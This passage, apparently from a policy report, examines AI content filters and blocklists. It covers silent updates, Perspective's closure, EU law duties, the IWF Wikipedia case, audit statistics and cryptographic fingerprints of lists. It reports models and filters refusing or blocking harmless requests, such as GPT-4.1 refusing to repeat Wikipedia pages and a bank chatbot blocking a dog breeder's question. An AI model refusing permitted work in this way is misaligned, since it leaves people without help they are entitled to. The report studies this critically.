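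The repetitions also showed that a single request can easily mislead. GPT-4.1 had not refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular rounds, but it refused it in 75 of the 100 repeated requests. It may have started refusing the page after the last regular round, or it may just have happened to comply in that round.

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, a more recent account of the project, Metaxa and Engler (2026) report that GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their usual level a week after the increase. They call the results preliminary and acknowledge that the data can't prove what caused the changes. OpenAI might have tested a new policy briefly and withdrawn it, or the two pages might have been a chance result. The timing of the Texas bill doesn't help decide between these explanations, because with 421 topics under observation, some changes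 will coincide with the news by chance.

The reasons the models gave for refusing don't help much either. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, but more than 380 times the model repeated a page longer than one it had refused as too long. GPT-5 sometimes returned an error message instead of a refusal, stating that OpenAI had "limited access to this content for safety reasons". OpenAI's developer guide didn't list this error. It seems to have come from a separate filter in front of the model. If so, a deployer could be using a filter that it hadn't chosen and couldn't look up.

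Methods for monitoring refusals can also become outdated when a model changes. The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't repeat", and they needed an almost entirely new set of phrases for GPT-5. A monitor that kept the old phrases could have reported a large fall in refusals just because the wording had changed. Even with the new phrases, the count left out answers in which a model gave a summary instead of the text without saying it was refusing.

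The work is also expensive for anyone without a large budget. The researchers estimated that running the model tests weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in fees. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. Twenty repetitions would raise the fees to roughly $220,000 to $290,000, though repeating only the suspicious cases would cost much less. A deployer testing 2,000 short texts on a free filter such as OpenAI's endpoint would not pay these fees.

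### The end of Perspective

A provider can also withdraw a filter altogether. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. The company's stated reasons are that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw isn't offering direct help with moving to another service, though it mentions that other tools took inspiration from Perspective.

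Unlike the retraining, the closure came with notice. Jigsaw set February 2026 as the deadline for new requests to use the service, so deployers had at least ten months to prepare, though some may not have known they needed to. A newspaper that gets its scores through commenting software such as Coral depends on the software's maker to choose a replacement, and its readers will have no say in the closure or the replacement.

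A deployer can't simply reuse its old threshold on a new filter, because a score of 0.8 means something different on each service. Before the closure, it can run its control set through both filters and look for a new threshold that blocks the same number of texts. If Perspective blocks 40 of the 2,000 at 0.8, the new filter might block 40 at 0.55. They may not be the same 40 texts, so someone should read the ones the filters disagree on. After December 31, a deployer will be able to make this comparison only with texts that Perspective has already scored.

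The closure also makes earlier research harder to check. Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that used Perspective to filter training data, grade language models, study online discussion or provide a standard for comparison. To preserve some of the evidence, they published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections. They included only scores and reference numbers, so other researchers will have to get the texts from the original collections, and some of the social media posts may have disappeared. Researchers also can't use the archive to find out how Perspective would have scored a new sentence, so they can't use it to repeat the swap test with different words.

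Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions for annotators. If it did, researchers could keep using Perspective by running it themselves, with the advantage that the model would no longer change.

### Why providers make quick, quiet changes

Hartmann and colleagues criticise Jigsaw for retraining Perspective without notice, but accept that it needed retraining. People invent new slurs and use coded language (ordinary words with a hostile meaning that outsiders don't recognise), so a filter that never changed would gradually miss more abuse.

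Speed matters in these cases. Suppose people start using "tourists" as a coded insult for immigrants, and the insult appears in 500 messages a day among a provider's customers. If the provider had to give 30 days' notice before acting, 15,000 of these messages would get through. Publishing the new rule in advance would also help the people using the insult, who could switch to another word before the rule took effect.

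Version pinning, the option to keep using one fixed, named version of a filter, protects a deployer from new mistakes but also keeps the old ones. A deployer that had been able to keep the 2020 version of Perspective would still be giving an Indonesian football club a toxicity score of 0.87. If thousands of deployers never upgraded, their users would continue to suffer from errors that the provider had already fixed.

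These are good reasons to act quickly and to keep some details private, but they don't justify hiding that a change has happened. A provider could block "tourists" in hostile messages today and publish a note tonight with the date and the category affected. Abusers would learn almost nothing from the note, since they can find out whether a word works by typing it. A deployer that saw a sudden increase in blocks that evening would know to check whether the change caused it. AWS already publishes dated notes about some changes to Bedrock's classifiers, so such notices are evidently practical.

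Even an improvement can cause trouble if nobody knows about it. If a website had raised its threshold to 0.75 because the old Perspective flagged too many harmless comments, it would have caught far fewer comments after the update. It could have lowered the threshold safely, but only if someone had realised that the scores had changed.

### Following one wrongful block

Suppose a bank's chatbot uses Bedrock's profanity list. In May, a dog breeder asks it, "Can I pay the vet in instalments for my bitch's operation?" and gets an answer. Breeders use "bitch" for any female dog. In June, the breeder asks the same question and the chatbot replies, "Sorry, the model cannot answer this question."

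The breeder doesn't know a filter exists, so she has no reason to suspect that a single word is the problem. She might conclude that the bank doesn't offer instalments. If she complains, she can only report that the same question used to work, and the bank's support staff may well assume the model is at fault.

The bank's engineers can explain more if they have kept Bedrock's detailed responses, which show that the profanity list caused the block by matching "bitch". The bank can then apologise and suggest a different word. But its engineers can't tell her why the question worked in May. AWS may have added the word or changed how the software matches it, or the bank may have turned the list on since then, and the bank can check only its own settings.

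The engineers also can't exempt the word without letting through everything else on the list. Without records, they can repeat the question today but can't find out what the filter would have done last month. Testing the question on the same provider's public chatbot could mislead them, since Lipphardt and colleagues found that a company's website and its service for developers can treat the same text differently.

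On Azure, which doesn't return the matched word, the engineers would have to guess it or resend the question with a different word removed each time.

AWS can presumably find out when it added a word and who approved it, but it hasn't published a procedure for sharing that information. It also has a reasonable defence, because the bank chose to turn on a general-purpose list and can decide what happens when a word matches. AWS has never dealt with the breeder and doesn't know that the bank has customers who breed dogs. The bank could reply, just as reasonably, that it couldn't have foreseen the problem because AWS won't let it read the list.

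If a classifier had blocked the question, even the provider, which has the most information, might not have been able to give the breeder a full explanation. Its engineers could confirm that the score rose from 0.4 to 0.6 after an update and test which words made the difference. They might still be unable to identify the training examples responsible, because a classifier learns from thousands of comments at once.

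### What the Digital Services Act requires

European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation. The main rules on moderation are in the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, which applies to "intermediary services" that carry or store information for their users. The strongest duties apply to hosting services, such as discussion forums, which store information that users provide, at those users' request.

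The Act calls the company running such a service the "provider". When a forum buys a filter from Microsoft, the provider is the forum, which is also the filter's deployer.

Article 14 requires intermediary services to describe in their terms, in plain language, any restrictions on what users may post and the tools they use for moderation, including automated ones. Services must also tell users about significant changes to the terms. But a silent update to a filter doesn't change the forum's terms. If the terms ban "profanity" and Microsoft adds 50 words to its list, the terms remain accurate, and the forum may not know about the new words.

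Article 15 requires a public report on moderation at least once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. A forum can estimate its error rate by checking a sample of decisions, without seeing inside the filter. But an annual figure can combine results from before and after the filter changed. If the filter wrongly blocked 1% of acceptable posts until June and 3% afterwards, the forum might report about 2%, which was not the true rate at any point in the year.

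Article 17 is the most useful to someone whose post has disappeared. A hosting service that removes or hides a post because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must give the author a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the rule the post broke, how it broke that rule, and how to challenge the decision. Small companies are not exempt, but the duty applies only if the service has the author's electronic contact details, and it doesn't cover deceptive bulk advertising.

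Larger online platforms must also offer a free complaints system for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so an automated system can't confirm its own mistake unchecked. Users can then seek a non-binding ruling from an independent body. None of this gives the forum control over a managed list. Forum staff can restore one breeder's post, but the filter will block the next breeder's post if it uses the same word.

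### Explaining a rule that the deployer can't see

A forum can meet part of Article 17 without knowing what is on the list. It can tell the author that its terms ban profanity and that an automated tool found some in the post. Whether this is "clear and specific" depends largely on what the filter returns. With Bedrock, the forum could name the word, but with Azure it could say only that the filter had detected profanity, so the author of a harmless post would not know which word triggered it.

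The article requires the explanation to be as precise "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". A forum could argue that it passed on everything Microsoft gave it. The author could answer that the forum chose those circumstances when it bought a filter that returns so little information. The article's wording allows both arguments.

The forum can avoid the problem by having a person read the post. Article 17 requires the forum to justify its decision under its own terms, which doesn't necessarily mean explaining how the classifier reached a score. A moderator who finds a real insult can give a reason the author will understand, and one who doesn't should restore the post. This works well for a forum with a few dozen blocks a day, but a service with thousands may have nobody available to read them.

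The breeder probably gets none of these protections. A bank's chatbot may keep a record of the questions it answers, but its customers aren't asking it to store or publish anything, so it is hard to describe it as a hosting service. The companies that sell filters are also hard to fit into these articles when they only check text for someone else. AWS and Microsoft run hosting services as well, but their customer there is the bank or the forum, not the person typing.

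### What model makers must tell businesses

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose AI models to give information to businesses that plan to build the models into their own systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* (text as of July 27, 2026). The information must be up to date and explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those businesses to meet their own legal duties. A bank building a chatbot on such a model would be entitled to this information, although the Act would call the bank the "provider" of the chatbot.

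The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information required about a model, including its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, size, licence and, where applicable, its training data and how that data was selected. The annex doesn't mention blocklists, filter thresholds or notices of changes to filters.

Some of the items in the annex could cover filters if regulators read them broadly. "The versions of relevant software related to the use" of the model might include a filter that the company supplies with it. The methods for selecting training data could include a word list like the one Google used for C4. A filter that stops a model from discussing immigration could also count as one of the model's limitations. But a company could meet the plain wording of the annex without identifying any blocked words.

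The Act's wording fits a filter sold separately less well, because a word list isn't an AI model and a classifier that only detects toxicity is hardly general-purpose. The documentation duty also excludes openly licensed models whose parameters and technical details are public, unless the Act classifies them as posing systemic risk. People can at least download and test those open models, and keep a copy that won't change.

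| Rule | Who has the duty | Who receives the information | Would it reveal a silent update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 14 | Intermediary services | Users | Only if the service's terms change |
| Digital Services Act, Article 15 | Intermediary services, except most small ones | The public | Perhaps, as a change in the yearly error rate |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Hosting services | The author of a restricted post | No, only the reasons for one decision |
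| AI Act, Article 53 | Makers of general-purpose models, with an exception for many open models | Businesses building on the model | Only if the documentation covers the filter |

A forum in the EU can therefore owe its users an explanation that depends on information its supplier has no clear duty to provide. The forum could argue under Article 53 that it needs details of the filter to comply with the law, but that article refers to duties under the AI Act itself, and the duty to give users reasons comes from the Digital Services Act. Article 53 also protects intellectual property and trade secrets, and Microsoft gave intellectual property as its reason for refusing to share Glint's list of sensitive words.

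## Arguments for and against publishing the list

Microsoft refused to show Glint's list of sensitive words even to a paying customer. Publishing a list means letting anyone read every entry. A provider could instead take a smaller step, such as showing the list to deployers in confidence or publishing some facts about it. Several arguments for publication support only these smaller steps.

### Who needs to read the list

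One argument for publishing the list is fairness. A blocklist is a rule about what people may write, and people should be able to read the rules that apply to them and object to bad ones.

These premises are reasonable, but they don't always require a provider to publish the whole list. The dog breeder whose question the bank's chatbot blocked needs to know that "bitch" caused the problem and who can fix it, but she doesn't need the other entries. EU law similarly gives the author of a removed post the reasons for that one decision.

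Some people never learn that a filter has blocked them. In 2000, some American schools, libraries and parents used commercial web filters that blocked whole sites. Critics told the U.S. Copyright Office (2000) that the filters' makers wouldn't show their lists even to the operators of the blocked sites. Word lists can have the same effect when developers use them to select training data. Nobody tells a health clinic that its page was left out of the C4 dataset, so the clinic can't ask why.

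Another argument is that the provider should let deployers read the list before they turn it on. Deployers have to deal with their customers' complaints about wrongful blocks, and they can't tell whether a list suits their business without reading it. Virgin Money, for example, could have quickly spotted the problem with blocking "virgin".

This argument is sound, but it supports showing the list to deployers, not to everyone. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, already does this with a far more sensitive list, which contains the addresses of web pages with child sexual abuse material. According to its *URL blocking FAQs*, internet companies that use the list can read it under a licence that forbids them to disclose it. AWS, by contrast, has published no terms that would let a bank that uses Bedrock read its list of swear words.

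The case for full publication is stronger for political words. Blocking them affects what people can say about public affairs, yet a provider can include them in a list it describes as a filter for offensive language. Readers can then discover them only by seeing the entries.

Copilot's list included "Israel" and "socialist". A provider might have a defensible reason for including such words, but it could publish that reason next to each word and let readers judge it.

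### What happened when Americans could decrypt filter lists

Publication could also make a list more accurate. The people who write a list can't foresee every innocent use of a word. Outsiders with different knowledge will notice mistakes that the writers miss, and the provider can then correct them.

The US government considered this argument three times in connection with web filters. The filters' makers encrypted their lists, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including compilations such as these lists. But every three years the Librarian of Congress can make exceptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

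In 2000, the Librarian of Congress made an exception that allowed people to decrypt filters' lists of blocked websites. Critics had told the U.S. Copyright Office that decryption was the only way to see what the lists contained, and one alleged that the filters had an error rate of 76%. No filter company objected, so the office heard from only one side, and its decision is weak evidence that disclosure is harmless.

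In 2003, filter companies argued that the exception would undermine their products and was unnecessary because some companies let people look up individual sites. Seth Finkelstein, who wasn't a lawyer and represented only himself, made most of the case for keeping the exception. The Register sided with him in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights* (2003). She concluded that looking up about a hundred of the millions of possible addresses was no substitute for reading the whole list.

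The Register also considered why the companies hadn't found the errors themselves. They were competing to block as much objectionable material as possible, so they had little reason to recheck sites already on their lists. Competition could in theory punish a company for blocking too much, but only if customers knew about it. She accepted that very few people would ever decrypt a list, but thought this didn't matter because those few could tell everyone else what they found.

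A Supreme Court decision that year strengthened the case. The court upheld a law that required libraries to install filters to receive federal money, partly because library users could ask staff to turn the filter off. The Register pointed out that people need to know how a filter performs before they can decide whether to ask.

The exception ended in 2006. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2006) attributes this to a lack of evidence. Supporters had to prove their case again each time, but they relied on the facts from 2003 and argued that nothing had changed. They offered no evidence that anyone had used the exception in the previous three years or would use it in the next three. The office said this didn't necessarily rule out renewal but suggested the exception was unnecessary. It didn't find that the filters had become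 accurate or that disclosure had harmed anyone.

The 2006 decision shows a practical weakness in the argument about errors, because outsiders may not read a list even when they are free to. Shutterstock's list was already public when Google used it to filter C4, and its mistakes still affected the training data. But because the list was public, Dodge and colleagues could later measure the damage.

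A similar exception today would help little with a service such as Bedrock. The web filters came with their lists, so researchers had a copy to decrypt. AWS runs its filter on its own computers, so researchers can read the list only if AWS shows it to them.

### Evasion, offence and commercial value

The most obvious argument for secrecy is that people who know which words a filter blocks can avoid them. Publishing the list therefore makes a filter less useful against people who are trying to get abuse past it.

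The American decisions don't settle this. The Register rejected a similar argument in 2003 because a web filter continues to block a site even if the user knows it is on the list. A word list is different because a writer who knows that a word is on it can choose another. Spam filters are a closer comparison because spammers also change their wording. The 2003 exception didn't cover lists used only to block email, but this was because the dispute was about web filters, not because the Register had found that publishing spam lists would do any harm.

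Abusers would learn little from seeing common swear words on a published list, since they can already test those words by typing them. But they would also learn, all at once, which new coded insults the provider had discovered. The provider could publish ordinary swear words immediately and coded insults after a delay of, say, six months.

Some people object to publishing the list because it is itself offensive, and readers who come across hundreds of slurs may be upset. That is a good reason to keep the list off a bank's help page, but a poor one for withholding it from people who choose to read it. Shutterstock put its list in a file on GitHub, which readers had to open deliberately, and a provider could also add a warning. GitHub stored Copilot's blocked terms as hashes, which kept the slurs out of plain view but also hid the fact that "Israel" was one of the terms.

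Microsoft kept Glint's list secret for a commercial reason. A company that spends money compiling a list has less reason to maintain it if rivals can copy it for free. In 2000, the U.S. Copyright Office acknowledged that secrecy might make companies more willing to offer filters, though nobody had made that argument to it. By 2003, the companies were objecting, but the Register found "virtually no plausible evidence" that the exception would harm the market for their lists. She didn't count sales a company might lose because customers learned about its mistakes, which she compared to the effect of a bad theatre review. One company had published addresses from its own list as advertising, to show that it blocked sites a competitor had missed.

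This is only limited evidence about full publication, because the exception let a few determined people decrypt the lists, which threatens a business much less than having to give every rival a copy. The commercial argument also depends on what is on the list. A list of common English swear words takes little work to compile, and Shutterstock gave its own away. But a regularly updated list of coded insults in 20 languages would take years of research, and a competitor would have good reason to copy it.

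### A Wikipedia page on a secret list

The case for secrecy is overwhelming for some lists. Anyone who read a list of web pages containing child abuse images could use it to find them. Looking at the images is a crime and harms the child again each time, so publishing the list would cause the harm it is meant to reduce. Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor for England and Wales, wrote *A Human Rights Audit of the Internet Watch Foundation* at the foundation's request. He thought the reasons for secrecy "very obvious" and considered it unreasonable to complain that the list made the process opaque.

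The Internet Watch Foundation accepts that blocking won't stop determined criminals and says it aims to protect people from finding the pages on its list by accident. Critics might conclude that keeping the list secret achieves little, since those criminals can find the material anyway. But a published list would also help curious people who wouldn't otherwise know where to look.

However, secrecy makes mistakes harder to discover, as the foundation's best-known case shows. On Friday, December 5, 2008, it added two Wikipedia addresses to its list, including that of the article about a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions. A member of the public had reported the album's cover, and the foundation judged it a potentially illegal image of a child. According to *Censorship in the United Kingdom disenfranchises tens of thousands of Wikipedia editors* (Walsh, 2008), the foundation said at the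 time that 95% of Britain's residential internet providers used its list.

Editors discovered the block because of a side effect. To check for the listed pages, the large internet providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few computers, which made thousands of people appear to be writing from the same few addresses. Wikipedia could no longer tell vandals from other users at those addresses, so it barred them all from editing anonymously. Editors complained and soon worked out the cause.

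Wikipedia's volunteer editors identified the two blocked pages just over three hours after the block began, according to *Technical aspects of the censoring of Wikipedia* (2008), a post on the computer security blog Light Blue Touchpaper. They were probably quick because the picture involved had already caused a row in the United States that May. The post estimates that a block would normally go unnoticed for days or weeks. A small website with no volunteer editors and no earlier controversy might never have found out.

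The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, protested. Its lawyer, Mike Godwin, later recalled being told that the Internet Watch Foundation had already held an appeal on Wikimedia's behalf and rejected it. He asked who had represented Wikimedia and got no answer, according to a quotation in the Open Rights Group's *Internet Watch Foundation*.

On December 9, the Internet Watch Foundation took the Wikipedia page off its list, though it still thought the image might be illegal. In a statement reproduced in *Internet Watch Foundation U-Turns on Wikipedia Block* (MarkJ, 2008), it said that the picture had existed for a long time and was widely available, and that its attempt to make such images less available had had "the opposite effect". The publicity had drawn attention to the picture, and publishing the list might do the same for other blocked material.

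### Pressure to change an entry

The reversal also bears on the last argument for secrecy, that publication invites lobbying. If people can see the entries, they will campaign to add or remove some. Well-organised groups will win more often, so the list will come to reflect their influence.

Out-Law News' *Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban* argued that the foundation had made a mistake by giving in to pressure. If so, secrecy hadn't protected it from pressure, because it changed its decision within four days. Secrecy had only limited the lobbying to an organisation that happened to discover the block and could attract worldwide attention. Pressure can also correct mistakes, as when breast cancer patients persuaded AOL to unblock "breast". Governments and large customers can lobby a provider in private whether or not it publishes its list, but if the list is secret, nobody else can see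 whether they succeeded.

A fair appeals procedure is better protection against lobbying, because it can apply the same test to a famous encyclopedia and a small website. In the January 2014 audit, Macdonald found the foundation's procedure too weak because the police had the final say. He recommended giving the final say to a retired judge, who would also lead inspections at least every two years.

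The Internet Watch Foundation's appeal procedure now has more stages. According to its *Complaints*, a senior member of staff who took no part in the original decision reassesses the page. If the appeal fails, the police assess the page too. The person appealing can then go to a tribunal, which must give written reasons for its decision, and that decision is final. The flow chart in the foundation's *Content assessment appeal process* shows this last appeal going to an independent inspector. If a listing causes a serious risk, the foundation removes the page from the list while it considers the appeal.

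The Internet Watch Foundation also has staff who check samples of decisions every day, and in *Audits and inspections* it promises an outside inspection every two years. In a 2022 report for the foundation, a team led by a retired High Court judge found that internal checkers intervened in 8% to 10% of decisions, mostly over technical errors. The previous inspection was in 2019, so the gap was three years rather than two.

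The inspectors were satisfied with the foundation's work, but they noted that nobody had ever appealed against an order to take material down. They also reviewed the complaints about the foundation's assessments, none of which had succeeded, and thought the outcomes reasonable. The lack of appeals may mean that the foundation makes very few mistakes, or that people don't want to draw attention to themselves by disputing a decision about child abuse images. The inspections are better evidence, because the inspectors could examine the foundation's decisions without waiting for someone to complain.

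### Why the answer depends on the entries

The arguments give different results for different lists.

| List | What the public could learn from it | What publication would cost | Who should be able to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Whether it blocks words with innocent uses, such as "bitch" | Slightly easier evasion and some offence | Anyone |
| Political terms | Which subjects the provider restricts | Little, apart from embarrassment to the provider | Anyone, along with the reasons |
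| Addresses of child abuse pages | Whether it blocks lawful pages | A directory of illegal material, with serious harm to children | Companies that use it, police and independent inspectors |

A provider can't justify a secret profanity list by pointing to the Internet Watch Foundation. The Open Rights Group's *Informal Censorship* criticises the foundation but acknowledges that the material the foundation deals with is fairly easy to identify and that few people object to its removal. The group considers this unusual among the kinds of content that organisations regulate. Macdonald also advised the foundation to stop dealing with adult pornography, because deciding whether it is illegal takes more complicated legal reasoning and so leads to more mistakes.

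By the same reasoning, secrecy is least risky when the law defines the category and trained people usually agree on what belongs in it. "Profanity" meets neither condition. AWS's list therefore needs more outside scrutiny than the foundation's, and there is much less reason to keep it secret.

A provider might keep swear words, political terms and the code words people use to find child abuse images in the same list. Publishing the whole list could help people find the images. This risk doesn't justify hiding the other entries, because the provider could move the code words to a separate list and publish the rest.

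### Disclosing part of a list

A provider that won't publish its list can still disclose something about it. Suppose a profanity list has 1,000 entries, including "socialist". The table shows what each form of disclosure would reveal about that word.

| Form of disclosure | What people can see | What they learn about "socialist" |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria only | The rules for adding entries | Nothing, because the rules mention only profanity |
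| Category counts | The number of entries of each kind | Nothing, if the provider counts it as profanity |
| Change log | The date and category of each change | That the profanity list changed on a certain day |
| Per-block explanation | The entry that caused a block, and the reason | That it is on the list, if they type it |
| Single-term lookup | Whether a particular word is on the list | That it is on the list, if they think to check |
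| Full list | Every entry | That it is on the list |

Criteria help people argue about what a filter should block, but they don't show whether the provider follows them. Total counts don't show this either. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Types of Reports* says its analysts confirmed 310,437 web addresses as criminal in 2025, which shows the scale of the work but not whether each decision was right. For a word list, counts by category would be more informative. If a provider reported 40 political terms, people would at least know to ask what they were.

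A change log helps deployers most, because they can consult it when blocks suddenly increase. If the log also names the words, it gradually becomes a published list of every word the provider has added since it began.

Explaining individual blocks helps the people affected without revealing the other entries. The Internet Watch Foundation's *URL List Policy and Blocking Good Practice* recommends that internet providers show anyone who tries to open a listed page a notice that gives the reason for the block, names the foundation as the source and links to the appeals procedure. Bedrock's default message includes none of this information, although a mistake about a swear word is much less sensitive than one about a listed page.

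The foundation can't force internet providers to use its notice. The Open Rights Group complains that companies using the list have often blocked pages without explanation. In 2008, some providers told customers that the Wikipedia page didn't exist. Godwin responded by calling for an end to "false or misleading error messages", as MarkJ reports.

Looking up single terms works well for someone who already suspects a particular word. It is much less useful for finding unexpected mistakes. Suppose that English has 50,000 words in common use and that 20 of the list's 1,000 entries are mistakes. The number of mistakes that a researcher can expect to find by looking up 100 random words is:

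100 × 20 / 50,000 = 0.04

The researcher therefore has only about a 4% chance of finding even one. Sensible guesses would improve the odds, but someone reading the whole list would have seen all 20 after 1,000 entries.

Unlimited lookups would be almost the same as publication, because a researcher could automatically check every word in a 50,000-word dictionary and miss little except phrases and rare words. This method wouldn't work for web addresses, since no dictionary contains them all. A provider that wanted to protect its list from competitors might limit each person to 100 lookups a day. At that rate, a researcher would need 500 days to check every word, and the provider could have changed the list many times by then.

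## Auditing a secret filter, or replacing it

Outsiders can check a filter by sending it texts and studying the results, even if the provider keeps its list secret. An inspector can also read the list in confidence, or the provider can publish a digital fingerprint of the list so that others can tell if it later changes. A deployer that still doesn't trust the filter can replace it and write the new filter's rules itself.

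### What 300 texts can prove

In a black-box audit, the auditor sends texts to a filter and studies its decisions without seeing inside it. The swap test for bias and the control-set test for silent updates are both black-box audits. A deployer may also simply want to know how often the filter blocks acceptable messages.

Suppose a bank picks 300 acceptable customer questions at random, sends them to its filter, and sees no blocks. The filter may still make mistakes. One that wrongly blocked one question in 500 would pass this test more than half the time. If *p* is the share of acceptable questions that the filter blocks, the probability that all 300 pass is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The bank can work out how large *p* would have to be for such a clean result to have only a 5% chance:

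(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the filter wrongly blocks less than about 1% of such questions. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts. If the filter had blocked one of the 300, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

A limit of 1% may not be very reassuring. If the bank's customers send 100,000 acceptable questions a month, the filter could be blocking almost 1,000 of them. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 texts with none blocked.

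Comparing two groups takes more texts. Suppose a filter blocks 2% of harmless messages in one dialect and 4% in another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, using the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The number of texts needed from each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With 1,140 texts per group, the auditor should expect about 23 blocks in one group and 46 in the other. With only 300 per group, the auditor should expect 6 and 12, and the audit would miss the difference about 70% of the time. A provider could then truthfully announce that a small audit had found "no significant difference" between dialects, even though one group's messages were twice as likely to be blocked.

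Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who makes 20 separate comparisons at the 5% level has about a 64% chance of at least one, even if the filter treats everyone alike. Using a 0.25% level for each comparison would correct for this, but the auditor would then need about 2,170 texts per group to detect the same difference.

### Choosing and paying for the texts

These calculations assume that the texts are a random sample of what people write and that each one is independent evidence. An auditor who fills a gap in one sentence 300 different ways has mostly tested that sentence. Ready-made collections can have a similar flaw. In their 2025 audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues cite a hate speech collection in which one person wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and another wrote 90% of the racist ones. A filter's results on that collection would depend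 heavily on a few people's writing habits.

The texts also have to be in the languages that customers use. Hartmann and colleagues' paper on Perspective's closure cites a study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. An audit in English alone would not have revealed this difference.

The queries are cheap. At the prices listed in the 2025 audit, sending a million 100-character texts would have cost about $100 on Amazon's service, $400 on Microsoft's and $500 on Google's. OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective were free, but Perspective allowed only one query a second, so a million queries would have taken almost 12 days.

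Reviewing the test messages costs more than running the queries. Someone has to judge a message acceptable before the auditor can call blocking it a mistake. If two people each spend 30 seconds per text on the 2,280 texts in the dialect comparison, the review takes 38 hours. The queries would have cost little more than a dollar on Google's service.

### What an outside test misses

A black-box audit can't reveal a bad entry if none of the test texts contains it. If one in 10,000 questions to the bank uses "bitch" for a female dog, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of including none of them. The bank's estimate of its average error rate could be sound even though the dog breeder gets a refusal every time she asks about her dog's operation.

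The audit also can't establish why the filter blocks something. By removing one word at a time, the auditor may find the word responsible, but not the provider's reason for listing it. If the filter is a classifier, the auditor can't tell which part of the training went wrong, and the provider needs to know that to correct the mistake properly.

### Reading the list in confidence

An auditor who can read the list doesn't have to guess which words to test. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) is a proposal by Google researchers for filters that run on people's phones. It distinguishes between two kinds of auditor. A "privileged" auditor can see the whole list and the material behind it, while an "unprivileged" one, such as a journalist or a judge, sees only what a user chooses to pass on about a particular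 block. An unprivileged auditor can investigate one person's complaint, but only a privileged auditor can look for mistakes that nobody has complained about.

A privileged auditor of a commercial filter would need more than the current list.

| Material | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Full list and matching rules | Which innocent words, names and phrases the filter blocks |
| Edit history | When each entry arrived, who approved it and why |
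| Annotation guide and information about annotators | Whether a classifier's mistakes follow from its instructions or from who labelled the examples |
| Random samples of blocked and passed texts | How often the filter is wrong in real use |

The edit history would settle the breeder's case by showing whether AWS added "bitch" between May and June. It could also show whether anyone had considered the word's other meaning.

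The samples would let the auditor estimate what share of blocks are mistakes. If 120 of 400 randomly chosen blocks are mistakes, the true share is probably between 25% and 35%. Finding missed abuse is harder because it is rare among the messages that pass. In the earlier example of a service with a million messages, only 0.2% of those that got through were abusive, so a sample of 400 would contain fewer than one on average. An auditor could find more by reading messages that scored just below the threshold, but couldn't use these to estimate how common missed abuse is. The samples would contain customers' private messages, so the provider would need a lawful way to share them and should remove names and account numbers first.

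A provider that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a lenient one, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Deployers could instead pay through a small addition to their fees, with an independent body choosing the auditor. Each would pay little, since thousands of businesses share one list. Thomas and colleagues avoid recommending who should have privileged access. Hartmann and colleagues insist that auditors be independent of the people who maintain the tool.

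Who sees an audit's findings also matters, because a report that goes only to the provider may change nothing. Hartmann and colleagues want maintainers to publish audit findings and the changes they make in response. This doesn't require publishing the list. For example, an auditor could announce that a profanity list contained 40 political terms and that the provider had removed 35. Deployers could then ask about the other five.

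Even after a thorough inspection, the auditor can't easily confirm that the provider is running the list in the report, and the provider can change the list the next day.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the list

Cryptography can narrow both gaps. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents cryptographic methods developed for a much more sensitive list, that of known child sexual abuse images. According to Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System*, the American charity NCMEC turns each photo it chooses into a hash and shares the hashes confidentially with technology companies. Unlike the hashes GitHub used for Copilot's words, these stay the same when a photo is changed slightly.

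With end-to-end encryption, a company can't see its users' pictures, so it can't check them against a blocklist in the ordinary way. Private hash matching lets the company find pictures that match the list without seeing the others or showing users the list. Apple proposed such a system for its online photo storage in 2021. Critics feared that governments would press Apple to add other material to the list, such as political images, and users would have had no way of knowing.

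The basic tool for checking a secret list is a commitment. The provider publishes a short fingerprint that depends on every entry but doesn't reveal any of them. For a list of four words, it could work like this:

1. The provider attaches a long, secret random number to each word and hashes the two together, producing the hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. The random numbers prevent the dictionary search that works on plain hashes such as Copilot's.
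2. It joins *h*₁ to *h*₂ and hashes the result, then does the same with *h*₃ and *h*₄.
3. It joins the two new hashes and hashes them again. The result is the fingerprint.
4. It publishes the fingerprint with the date and a digital signature, which proves who issued it.
5. Each time the list changes, it publishes a new fingerprint.

In symbols, with *H* for the hash function:

fingerprint = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

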